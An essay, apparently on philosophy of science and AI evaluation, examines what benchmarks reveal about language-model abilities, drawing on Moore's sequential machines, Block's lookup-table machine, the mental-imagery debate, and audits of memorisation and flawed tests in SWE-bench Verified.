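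For Cronbach and Meehl, a valid test should agree closely with other tests of the same attribute and less closely with tests of other things. Two of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests fail this standard. Both were drawn largely from the same set of elementary mathematics questions, one to measure quantitative reasoning and the other to measure mathematical accomplishment. They correlated with each other at only .35, the lowest figure in the table, but at .68 and .59 with a test of medical and health knowledge. Noise explains only part of this, since two tests this reliable could have correlated at up to about .80. These figures alone do not justify claiming that both tests measure a distinct mathematical ability.

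Freiesleben thinks that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He finds Borsboom's account too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to possess reasoning beyond behaving in certain ways. Research into the inner workings of language models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as representing the Golden Gate Bridge or doing addition. But he wants to keep talking about capabilities, because it helps people describe and predict what models do. Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of whether attributes such as reasoning exist, but it is little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane says that conclusions about theoretical attributes typically need a network to support them.

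Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a place in a network that identifies them uniquely. If reading and specialised knowledge relate to everything else in the same way, we can't use the network to tell them apart. The two hardly differ in Ilić and Gignac's data, where the history tests, which were meant to measure reading, correlate at .94 to .96 with the knowledge tests. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can't give the same people hundreds of tests, but researchers can easily give that many to a language model. He is right that this produces far more data, but it will help only if some of the extra tests relate differently to the two abilities.

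Researchers also cannot easily tell which network to use. Freiesleben would begin with the one psychologists have worked out for people, so that "reasoning" keeps its familiar meaning, though he allows that the network for language models may turn out differently. Ilić and Gignac began in much the same way, and the four human abilities they started with did not fit. Kearns concludes from such differences that researchers should build up from the data instead of carrying human theories over to language models. But if an attribute gets its meaning from its place in a network, changing the network changes the meaning. Someone who reads that a model is good at reasoning will expect everything that goes with good reasoning in people, and will be wrong more often the more the two networks differ.

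A constructive empiricist can adopt either Cronbach and Meehl's account of test validity or Messick and Kane's, because neither requires belief in a hidden ability. But on Borsboom's account, someone who is agnostic about whether a reasoning ability exists must also be agnostic about whether any benchmark is a valid test of it.

### What a model would do

An ability is more than a record of performances. A model that can solve a certain kind of equation would solve one if asked, even if nobody ever asks. Constructive empiricism concerns only what actually happens. A theory could be right about every answer that any language model ever gives and still be wrong about how a model would have answered a question nobody asked it. This error wouldn't count against the theory's empirical adequacy, but it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

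James Ladyman, a philosopher of science, argued in 2000 that van Fraassen also relies on claims about what would happen. To call something observable is to say that we would observe it if it were in front of us under the right conditions. Jupiter's moons are observable in this sense because an astronaut close enough would see them with the naked eye. If such claims are objectively true, an empiricist has to accept facts about what would happen, which nobody can observe. If they aren't, the line between observable and unobservable, on which constructive empiricism depends, is arbitrary.

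Bradley Monton and van Fraassen replied in 2003. They deny that there are facts about mere possibilities, but hold that a "would" statement can still be true once the context settles which actual facts to keep fixed. If we keep fixed the size of the moons, how they reflect light and how human eyes work, it follows that somebody near them would see them. Ladyman objected that something has to make these the right facts to keep fixed.

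In one respect, Monton and van Fraassen's reply works better for language models than for people. A model's parameters can stay the same from one day to the next, and if the software makes no random choices, they determine the model's answer to any question. Claims about what the model would have answered then follow from facts about the actual program, and we can often check them by asking the model.

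Many disagreements about abilities arise because people keep different things fixed. A model may fail a problem in one wording and solve it in another, or solve it only with a calculator. The claim that the model can solve the problem is true if we keep only its parameters fixed, but false if we also keep fixed the wording it failed on. On Monton and van Fraassen's view, there is no further fact about whether the model really has the ability. Testers can accept this as long as they state the conditions they tested under. But a factor model, read literally, gives each language model one true value of *g*, whatever conditions the testers chose.

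### Questions that nobody has asked yet

In 1994 the philosopher Gideon Rosen compared the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning right about all observable phenomena, past, present and future, with the claim that it is right about all phenomena observed so far. Our present evidence fits both claims equally well. So if it is unreasonable to believe in unobservable things whenever a rival theory fits the evidence equally well, it is also unreasonable to believe that any theory is empirically adequate, which van Fraassen requires for accepting a theory. Van Fraassen can grant this because he doesn't use the argument from underdetermination, and he admits that empirical adequacy goes far beyond what anyone can know at a given time.

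Rosen's point applies to every prediction about unseen test questions, even if we don't posit any ability. Suppose an examiner asks an agent 100 questions from a pool of 10,000, and the agent gets 80 right. An optimist expects the agent to get about 80% of the whole pool right. A pessimist expects it to get only 20% of the remaining 9,900 right. Both predictions fit the 100 answers so far, and neither is about anything unobservable, since anyone can read the questions and the answers.

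It helps to know how the examiner chose the questions. If the pessimist is right, the agent gets 2,060 of the 10,000 questions right, and the chance that a random hundred would include 80 or more of those is less than one in 10³⁵. The pessimist therefore has to believe in an extremely unlikely accident if the examiner drew the questions at random, but not if the examiner took them from a published list that the agent could have studied.

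Random choice supports predictions only about the pool from which the examiner chose. In Kearns's second experiment, the method with the lowest errors learned from the weaker 80% of the models how the missing puzzle related to the estimated capabilities. Its average error was 0.86 on those models and 1.16 on the stronger 20%. The error of predictions from size alone rose from 1.70 to 3.56. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and the ability to carry out tasks independently that newer models were gaining. A factor model of those scores may not suit the models of 2026. Someone who doesn't believe in *g* still takes this risk when predicting new scores from old ones, because the pattern may not continue.

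## Machines that behave alike and work differently

Two agents that would give the same answer to every possible question might still reach their answers in quite different ways. We might hesitate to call one of those ways thinking, even though it seems natural to say that the agents have the same abilities.

### Boxes that nobody can open

The American mathematician Edward Moore worked out what tests can reveal about very simple machines in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* ("Gedanken-experiment" means "thought experiment"). Each machine is a sealed box with a fixed number of internal states, and its current state determines what its display shows. When a button is pressed, the current state and the button together determine the next state. An experimenter may press buttons and read the display but may not open the box.

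Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in a longer one. The second machine can be a copy of the first with an added counter that changes its behavior after the experiment ends.

Unlike Kukla's invented rivals, which no test could expose, Moore's second box does eventually behave differently, but the experimenter doesn't know how long to wait. The doubt concerns observations nobody has made yet, as with Rosen's point about empirical adequacy.

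Three boxes, each with one button and one lamp, are enough to show this. Box P cycles through two states, with the lamp off in the first and on in the second. Box Q cycles through three states: off, on, off. Box R cycles through four: off, on, off, on. Each press moves a box to its next state. All three start in their first state, and the experimenter reads the lamp before the first press and after every press.

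| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (two states) | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Q (three states) | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| R (four states) | off | on | off | on | off | on |

Somebody who stops after three readings can't tell P from Q, but the fourth reading separates them.

Moore also proved a more encouraging result. If an experimenter knows that a box has at most *n* states, any two states that can be told apart at all can be told apart within *n* − 1 readings. The first reading sorts the states into groups by what the display shows. Each further reading can split some of these groups, because states that look the same now may lead to states that look different. If a further reading splits no group, no later reading will. So each reading must add at least one group until the sorting is finished. The first reading gives at least two groups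 if any states can be told apart, and *n* states can form at most *n* groups, so the sorting takes at most *n* − 1 readings.

We can compare two boxes in the same way by treating their states as belonging to one larger box. P and Q have five states between them, so if they differ, four readings are enough to show it, and in this case all four are necessary. For two boxes with up to *n* states each, 2*n* − 1 readings are enough.

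This also limits how small a rival can be. A box that matches P for a hundred readings and then differs from it must have at least a hundred states. Each further match therefore rules out some rivals small enough to be plausible, but never all of them.

With more than one button, the experimenter has to try different sequences of presses, restarting the box each time. Comparing two boxes with two buttons and up to three states each takes at most 16 sequences of four presses. With up to twenty states each, it takes at most about 275 billion sequences of 38 presses. Some boxes do require very long searches. A combination lock with twenty states might open only after one particular sequence of nineteen presses, and someone pressing buttons at random would probably take it for a box that does nothing.

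Restarting matters because an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to find. Suppose a box has three states, A, B and C, in which the lamp is off, and a fourth, D, in which it is on. The buttons work like this:

| Starting state | Red button leads to | Blue button leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | D | D |

Pressing red shows whether the box started in A or B, because the lamp comes on only if it started in A. Pressing blue distinguishes A from C. But pressing red puts the box in D whether it started in A or C, and pressing blue puts it in C whether it started in A or B, so no later press can tell those starting states apart. If the box started in A, nobody with only one box and one attempt can establish this. Moore compared results of this kind to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A second copy of the box solves the problem. Testing people is more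 like having a single box, because taking one test gives a pupil practice for the next, whereas researchers can run a language model again from exactly the same starting point.

Box R will always behave like box P, although it has twice as many states. An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states a box could have can find out everything it would do, but not how many states it uses.

### A conversation from a list

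The difference between P and R seems to matter little, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block described a machine for which the difference in inner workings seems to matter a great deal. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in behaving in a certain way, which many people had taken from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which.

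Block first made this idea as strong as he could. He removed the human judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead assumed, for the sake of argument, that we can define a sensible reply. He also spoke of a capacity to reply sensibly, because a paralysed person or somebody pretending to be stupid still has the capacity without showing it. On the resulting view, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not a high IQ.

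People could type only finitely many different sequences of sentences in an hour. A hypothetical team, very large, clever and well-funded, picks out all the sequences in which one party's contributions are sensible and stores them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour.

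This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The team did all the thinking when it wrote the replies. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Pfungst's method of making sure that nobody present knew the answers would not expose Block's machine. Hans the horse was more like the two-way radio that Block uses as a comparison, which gives sensible replies only because an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the machine's stored conversations never hear the questions, and might all be dead by the time somebody types one. The machine gives right answers without outside help in every test that lasts an hour or less.

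Block accepts that something can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who converse, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to use different methods from ours. He thinks it would be absurd to decide that they weren't intelligent after all. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up a stored reply, doesn't count as intelligent.

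Another objection is that Block has simply given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are in effect playing each other. Anyone who finds this out will stop regarding Jones's games as evidence of genius, and won't think they have changed the meaning of "genius", because people already accept that good performances can be misleading.

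Block thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it processes information, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but he admits that he can't say much more. He also considers a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. That calculation is complex, but he is still inclined to say that the computer doesn't think, though he admits that his argument for this is incomplete. One can agree with him about the machine that uses a list of conversations and still disagree about the computer.

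### How large the list would have to be

The machine could never exist in practice. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. A smaller version stores one reply to each thing the other person might say at each point. If the person types fifty sentences, it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so a machine that stored one reply on each particle would have room for replies to only the first five remarks.

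Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases too. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. But people who test real agents usually want to know whether good performance is evidence of a process other than retrieval, and for that question the size of the list matters a great deal.

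For example, there are 10²⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits. A program with a trillion parameters that stored one sum in each would have the answer to one question in a hundred million. If it gets twenty randomly chosen sums right, it can't have looked them all up, though it may still use a method that fails on longer numbers. As with Moore's boxes, a short test is informative because the machine's size is limited.

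Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Daniel Dennett accordingly suggested that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion. Block objects that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He adds that people may not avoid the explosion either, but only postpone it long enough for practical purposes, and that a list might do the same in a short enough test. Dennett's condition does concern the inside of the system, but someone who accepts it can still be indifferent to almost every other detail of how the system works.

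### Can the list hold a conversation?

Some philosophers think that an ability is just reliable success. Gilbert Ryle held that to call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden cause of its breaking. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of meaning as a person, whatever its internal mechanisms.

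On this view, the list machine has the ability to hold an hour's conversation. Block himself says that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, and denies only that it is intelligent. If "ability" means being able to do something reliably, as it has so far in these cases, then looking up the answers in a complete list explains how the machine has the ability, and isn't a rival to the claim that it does. If "ability" means reasoning of a certain kind, then looking up the answers is a rival explanation, and even a perfect record on every possible test would not rule it out.

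Chess programs already use complete lists of this kind, though for a much smaller task. For endings with at most seven pieces, programmers have worked backwards from checkmate and stored the result of best play from every position. A program that consults this table never turns a won ending into a draw or a loss. One person may say that it plays such endings perfectly, and another that it can't play them at all and merely reads off the moves. Both expect the same moves from it, so no game could show which of them is right.

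Most disagreements about real test-takers differ from this one because most lists are incomplete. The agent in the earlier example that remembered many of the answers did well on the original test but badly on fresh questions. It didn't have the ability in either sense, because its success wasn't reliable. So a tester who requires success on new questions will usually reach the same verdict as one who requires the right process.

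The two senses can lead to different conclusions when the task changes. If stalemate were changed to count as a win in chess, the stored table would be wrong in many positions until somebody recalculated it, whereas a good player could adapt during the game. This is again a difference in behaviour, but on a task that the original test didn't include. People who ask how a machine gets its answers are often asking, in effect, how well it would do on tasks that nobody has thought of testing.

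### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how the human mind stores visual information, and both sides took the two rival accounts seriously. People often say that imagining a scene is like looking at a picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that the term "mental imagery" is used both for this experience and for hypothetical picture-like representations in the mind or brain, and the dispute was about the representations. Researchers such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn thought that the mind stores visual information in a spatial form. Others, including Zenon Pylyshyn, thought that it stores propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "a curved line joins the top of the vertical line to its middle".

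Response-time experiments seemed to support the idea that people use mental pictures. In one by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) showed that both theories can explain this result. In his picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps, and then compares it with a stored upright letter. In his propositional model, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, including one that gives the angle of its main axis. It changes this angle in small steps, then compares the list with a stored one. If each step is 10 degrees and takes 25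 milliseconds, and everything else takes 500 milliseconds, both models predict a response time of 650 milliseconds for a letter tilted by 60 degrees and 800 milliseconds for one tilted by 120 degrees.

A mind with a list of statements could change the angle in a single step, so the list model needs an extra assumption to explain why the mind takes time. The picture model needs one too, because a computer can turn a picture at any speed. Anderson argues that assuming small, slow changes in the angle is no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow turns of a picture.

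He then proved a general result. Suppose there is a function *f* that turns every picture the mind might use into a description, and that it never turns two different pictures into the same description. Then its inverse, *f*⁻¹, turns the descriptions back into pictures. If the picture model changes its pictures with an operation *T*, the propositional model can use the operation

*T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹,

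which means: turn the description back into a picture, apply *T*, and turn the result into a description. If *T* changes picture *x* into picture *y*, then *T*\* changes *f*(*x*) into *f*(*y*). The same method gives the propositional model a rule for choosing its answer. The two models therefore go through matching steps and always give the same answer. Their response times match too, if the propositional model can carry out its three operations in the time that the picture model needs for one.

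That last condition is strong, and Anderson concedes that better knowledge of the brain might rule it out. He adds that the mimic is often much simpler than the formula suggests. In the letter example, the mimic only has to change one number.

Despite the proof, a model that specifies both the representations and the processes can be falsified, because it makes definite predictions. If they fail, every model that mimics it fails too. Anderson thought that behaviour could not establish which of these equivalent models is true. He thought that considerations such as simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, but that only decisive evidence from the brain could show whether the representations were pictures or propositions.

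Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support this conclusion, because the form of a representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. For example, we can convert Roman numerals into Arabic numerals and back without loss, but multiplying XLVII by XXIX is harder than multiplying 47 by 29. To match the times of a mind that used Arabic numerals, a mind that did all its sums in Roman numerals would have to carry out each step much faster, and we may have independent evidence of how fast it works.

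Pylyshyn also rejected the claim that behaviour couldn't decide the matter, even though he opposed the theory of mental pictures. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn asked which features of people's behaviour come from the fixed machinery of the mind and which from what people know or want. This question leads to experiments. In 1978 Kosslyn and his colleagues reported studies of how people scan mental images. The textbook chapter *5.8 Theories of Mental Representation* presents these studies as a way of testing the two theories. In the best-known study, people memorised a map of an imaginary island and then imagined a speck moving from one landmark to another. The further apart the landmarks were, the longer people took, as they would if they were scanning a picture.

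Pylyshyn suggested that people know it takes longer to look across a greater distance, and that they reproduce the extra time when asked to imagine doing it. When he and a colleague had people imagine a light going out at one place on a map and coming on at another, response times no longer increased with distance. This result counts against the theory that images have a fixed spatial structure that forces the mind to cross the space between two points, but it is compatible with a picture model in which attention can jump. The behavioural evidence therefore ruled out one particular combination of representation and process, as Anderson had said it could.

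Anderson also imagined decisive evidence in the form of a grid on the surface of the brain that corresponded to a picture of an object. Four years later, Roger Tootell and his colleagues found something like it in monkeys. While a monkey looked at a pattern of rings and spokes, a distorted but recognisable copy of the pattern appeared in the activity of a visual area at the back of its brain. But the monkey was seeing the pattern, not imagining it.

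From the 1990s on, Kosslyn and others found that the corresponding area in people often became active when they formed mental images with their eyes closed, although some studies found no such activity. In 1999 Kosslyn's group used magnetic pulses to disrupt the area, and people became slower at judging both remembered patterns and patterns in front of them. This is better evidence than the scans alone, because it suggests that the area contributes to imagery and isn't just active at the same time. However, some people blinded by damage to this area still report vivid images.

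Pylyshyn remained unconvinced, arguing that activity laid out like a picture doesn't have to work like a picture, because the parts of the brain that use it may ignore the layout. Whether they do depends on how later steps use the activity. Researchers can rarely observe or change those steps in a human brain, but they can read and alter every internal value in an artificial neural network.

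## SWE-bench Verified: solved, remembered or wrongly marked

Block's talking machine could never exist because its list of replies would be too long, but the answers to a published benchmark make a short list. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, so the training data may include those answers. This became a serious worry for SWE-bench Verified, which for about a year and a half was the standard measure of how well language models repair software. An audit in 2026 found that many of its marks were unreliable for a different reason.

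### How a repair gets its mark

The benchmark consists of 500 real faults from twelve open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. Each fault was reported on GitHub and repaired by the project's developers. A model gets the report, called an issue, and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the fault. Hidden tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the results, then determine the mark. Some fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair. Others should pass both before and after, to show that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

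"Verified" means that people checked the problems. The original 2023 SWE-bench included vague issues and tests that rejected good repairs. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers reviewed the problems, three for each. They looked at 1,699 problems, and 500 remained. The benchmark's website describes these 500 as solvable from the information the model gets.

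OpenAI's GPT-4o repaired about a third of the faults in SWE-bench Verified when the company published the benchmark in August 2024. The best score rose to 74.9% a year later and 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Companies quoted their scores when they released new models, and the industry read the rise as progress towards software engineering without human help.

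### The audit of February 2026

By then the rise had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and picked out the 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently examined each of these, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

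In 49 of the 82, the tests require the repair to be made in one particular way. For example, one issue is a request for type information in diagrams in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests check for something that isn't requested in the issue. In one of these, the developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model gets a description of only one. The other 7 have other flaws.

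OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It gave GPT-5 the reference repairs, which the developers wrote, and had it question three other models about each problem over 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID, reproduced the exact expression that the repair uses to check usernames. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the issue for some problems.

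These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many marks the models gained from it. OpenAI writes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure.

### What a perfect programmer would score

If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, a programmer who repaired every fault correctly would pass only the other 418 and score 83.6%. This is a rough figure. The engineers examined only the problems that o3 struggled with, so the other 362 may include unfair tests that o3 passed because it remembered what they required. An unfair test also isn't always impossible to pass, since somebody might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`. If a programmer with no inside knowledge passes a share *q* of the flawed problems, the expected score is

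(418 + 82*q*) / 500,

which is 83.6% if *q* is zero, 87.7% if it is a quarter and 91.8% if it is a half.

In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, averaged over five attempts. That is an average of 469.5 of the 500 problems, so the model must have passed more than 51 of the 82 flawed problems on average, even if it passed all 418 others.

Memory would explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them suggests that it relied on memory. The tests for that problem require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The reasoning included a note that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1. But a well-read Django developer might know this without having seen the benchmark.

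A strong model could also score above 83.6% without remembering any answers. It may guess what the developers would do from conventions in the surrounding code, and it may fix nearby faults that nobody mentioned, which helps with tests that check too much. The engineers may also have been too strict. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors, and had called the rate relatively low. On that estimate, a perfect programmer would score at least 90 to 95%, and a score of 93.9% would need little or no help from memory. By September 2026, however, Epoch AI had labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

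Anthropic tried to measure how much memory affected its new model's score. It had a Claude model compare each repair with the reference repair and estimate how likely it was to have come from memory, ignoring any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then rescored the models without the problems whose repairs looked memorized. At its main setting, which removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark it checked, the new model's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so memory of this kind probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

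But the check concerns the difference between two models, both of which may have seen answers. It could also miss a model that remembers a single function name and writes the rest itself. In one case the model apparently both solved the problem and remembered the answer. It derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference repair and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

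Uncertainty about the highest possible score also affects other inferences from the results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to level off at an unknown score well below 100%, so "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

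### Marks that are too generous

Flawed tests can also let wrong repairs pass. In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five months later, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable.

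Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, or instructions that leave out or contradict what the tests require. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks were impossible, except those with tests that check too little, a perfect programmer would score 75.3% by the engineers' count of broken tasks and 76.7% by the agents' count. The best score is higher than both, whether through luck, good guessing or memory. The rise is harder to explain by bad marking, because every model faced the same tests.

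METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected many of the repairs, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers covered 3 of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems. A maintainer may reject a working repair because it is badly written, so not every rejected repair had been wrongly passed by the tests.

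Some issues contain the solution in their text or comments. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful repairs were for such issues. A model can copy the solution from the issue without having memorized it and without much skill.

A single score can therefore be too low or too high as a measure of skill. Suppose that three models each pass 404 of the 500 problems, or 80.8%, for different reasons:

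| Invented model | Own correct repairs that pass | Own correct repairs that fail | Remembered repairs that pass | Wrong repairs that pass | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but strictly marked | 404 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 404 |
| Helped by memory | 300 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 404 |
| Generously marked | 344 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 404 |

The first model can repair 97% of the faults by itself, the second 60% and the third 73%. As with the agents that scored 80 out of 100 for different reasons, fresh problems would expose the model that relies on memory. If the new tests had the same flaws, somebody would have to read the repairs to tell the other two apart.

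### Fresh questions

The simplest way to check whether a model remembers a test is to write new questions of the same kind. An early example is GSM1k (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The researchers wrote about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems in the first version of the paper, and up to 8% lower in a later one. Several families of models did worse at almost every size, but the scores of the strongest models of the time hardly fell.

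New questions should match the old ones in difficulty, because otherwise scores may fall only because the new questions are harder. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that GPT-4 got 65% of the physics questions right on the fixed, public part of SciEval, a science benchmark, but only 26% on newly generated ones. Fodor attributes the drop to contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. If the generated questions also needed more calculation, that would explain part of the drop.

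Contamination doesn't always raise scores, either. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, were in its training data. It rewrote 100 items, for instance by asking for the second-lowest curve on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and models from two rival companies scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

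To check for memory, researchers can test a model on software faults reported after its release. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer ones from a similar benchmark, SWE-rebench. Nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the model remembered the older problems.

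### The same fault in different code

Chen and colleagues therefore changed how the original problems looked but left the bugs in place. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. They tested each change separately and then all together. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

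| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination, which may be why its score fell furthest. None of the four models was among the strongest of its time.

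Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so a benchmark that only paraphrases its questions may hide the problem. Changing the names had a larger effect. In one Django task, a model needed 217 steps instead of 37 to find the fault, although it made the same repair.

The renaming also removes legitimate clues. It can turn `QuerySet`, a sensible name for a set of database results, into `LedgerSuite`, which would confuse any programmer. To check whether this made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to the 110 newer problems, and GPT-5.4-mini still solved 17.3%. This is weak support for their view that the model had relied on familiar code, because 17.3% is only about 19 problems. If the model had lost the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

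Knowing Django well is also different from remembering a particular repair. An employer might value a programmer who knows Django well, but not because of a score on a test meant to show how that programmer would cope with unfamiliar code.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, altered questions more drastically. They had models delete parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, then combined several damaged versions of each question. They argue that a model with no memory of the benchmark shouldn't do better on the combined versions than on one faithful copy, but several models did. Those models may have remembered the benchmark, or they may have benefited from reading several versions of a question, especially if the model that rewrote it had added part of the solution.

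### Leaving out the problems a model has probably seen

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) kept the original problems and tried to work out which ones each model had seen in training. Training data usually include a recent copy of each project, so a model probably trained on the developers' repair if it was still in the code when the company stopped collecting data. The researchers first tested whether a model could complete rare snippets from a project, which would suggest that it had trained on that project. They then checked whether each repair was still in the code at the model's cutoff date.

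On three open models with known training data, the method would correctly tell a seen problem from an unseen one about nine times in ten. For each of the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Wu and colleagues then removed the problems it had probably seen. Success on problems that take a person one to four hours fell by more than 20% of its original value for all ten entries. On shorter problems it fell by less than 10%. But only about 45 of the 500 problems take longer than an hour, so the larger drop is based on few cases.

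Across all the problems, the fall in scores shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. A fall of 5.2% would lower a score of 80% to about 76%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models rely less on memory. However, the remaining problems are those whose fixes the developers later removed or rewrote, and these may be harder than average. If so, weaker models' scores would fall more than stronger models' even if no model remembered anything. The ranking of models changes less than the scores do, and Wu and colleagues think the benchmark still reflects real improvement.

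### When similar repairs are not evidence of memory

Comparing a model's repair with the reference repair is not enough to show whether the model remembered it. A model can remember the idea of a repair and write it differently, and two programmers can independently write the same line. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in systems that run on several computers, makes this comparison. Of the 204 repairs that passed, 53 were very similar to the developers' own. The researchers found that 47 of the 53 came from six problems in which the fault left little choice about how to repair it.

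*Cross-Context Verification* instead assumes that a model's answers should vary between fresh starts if it works the problem out, but stay the same if it remembers the answer. The six problems in *DDBench* are a difficulty for this test too, because a model that reasons well will keep finding the same repair if only one is sensible.

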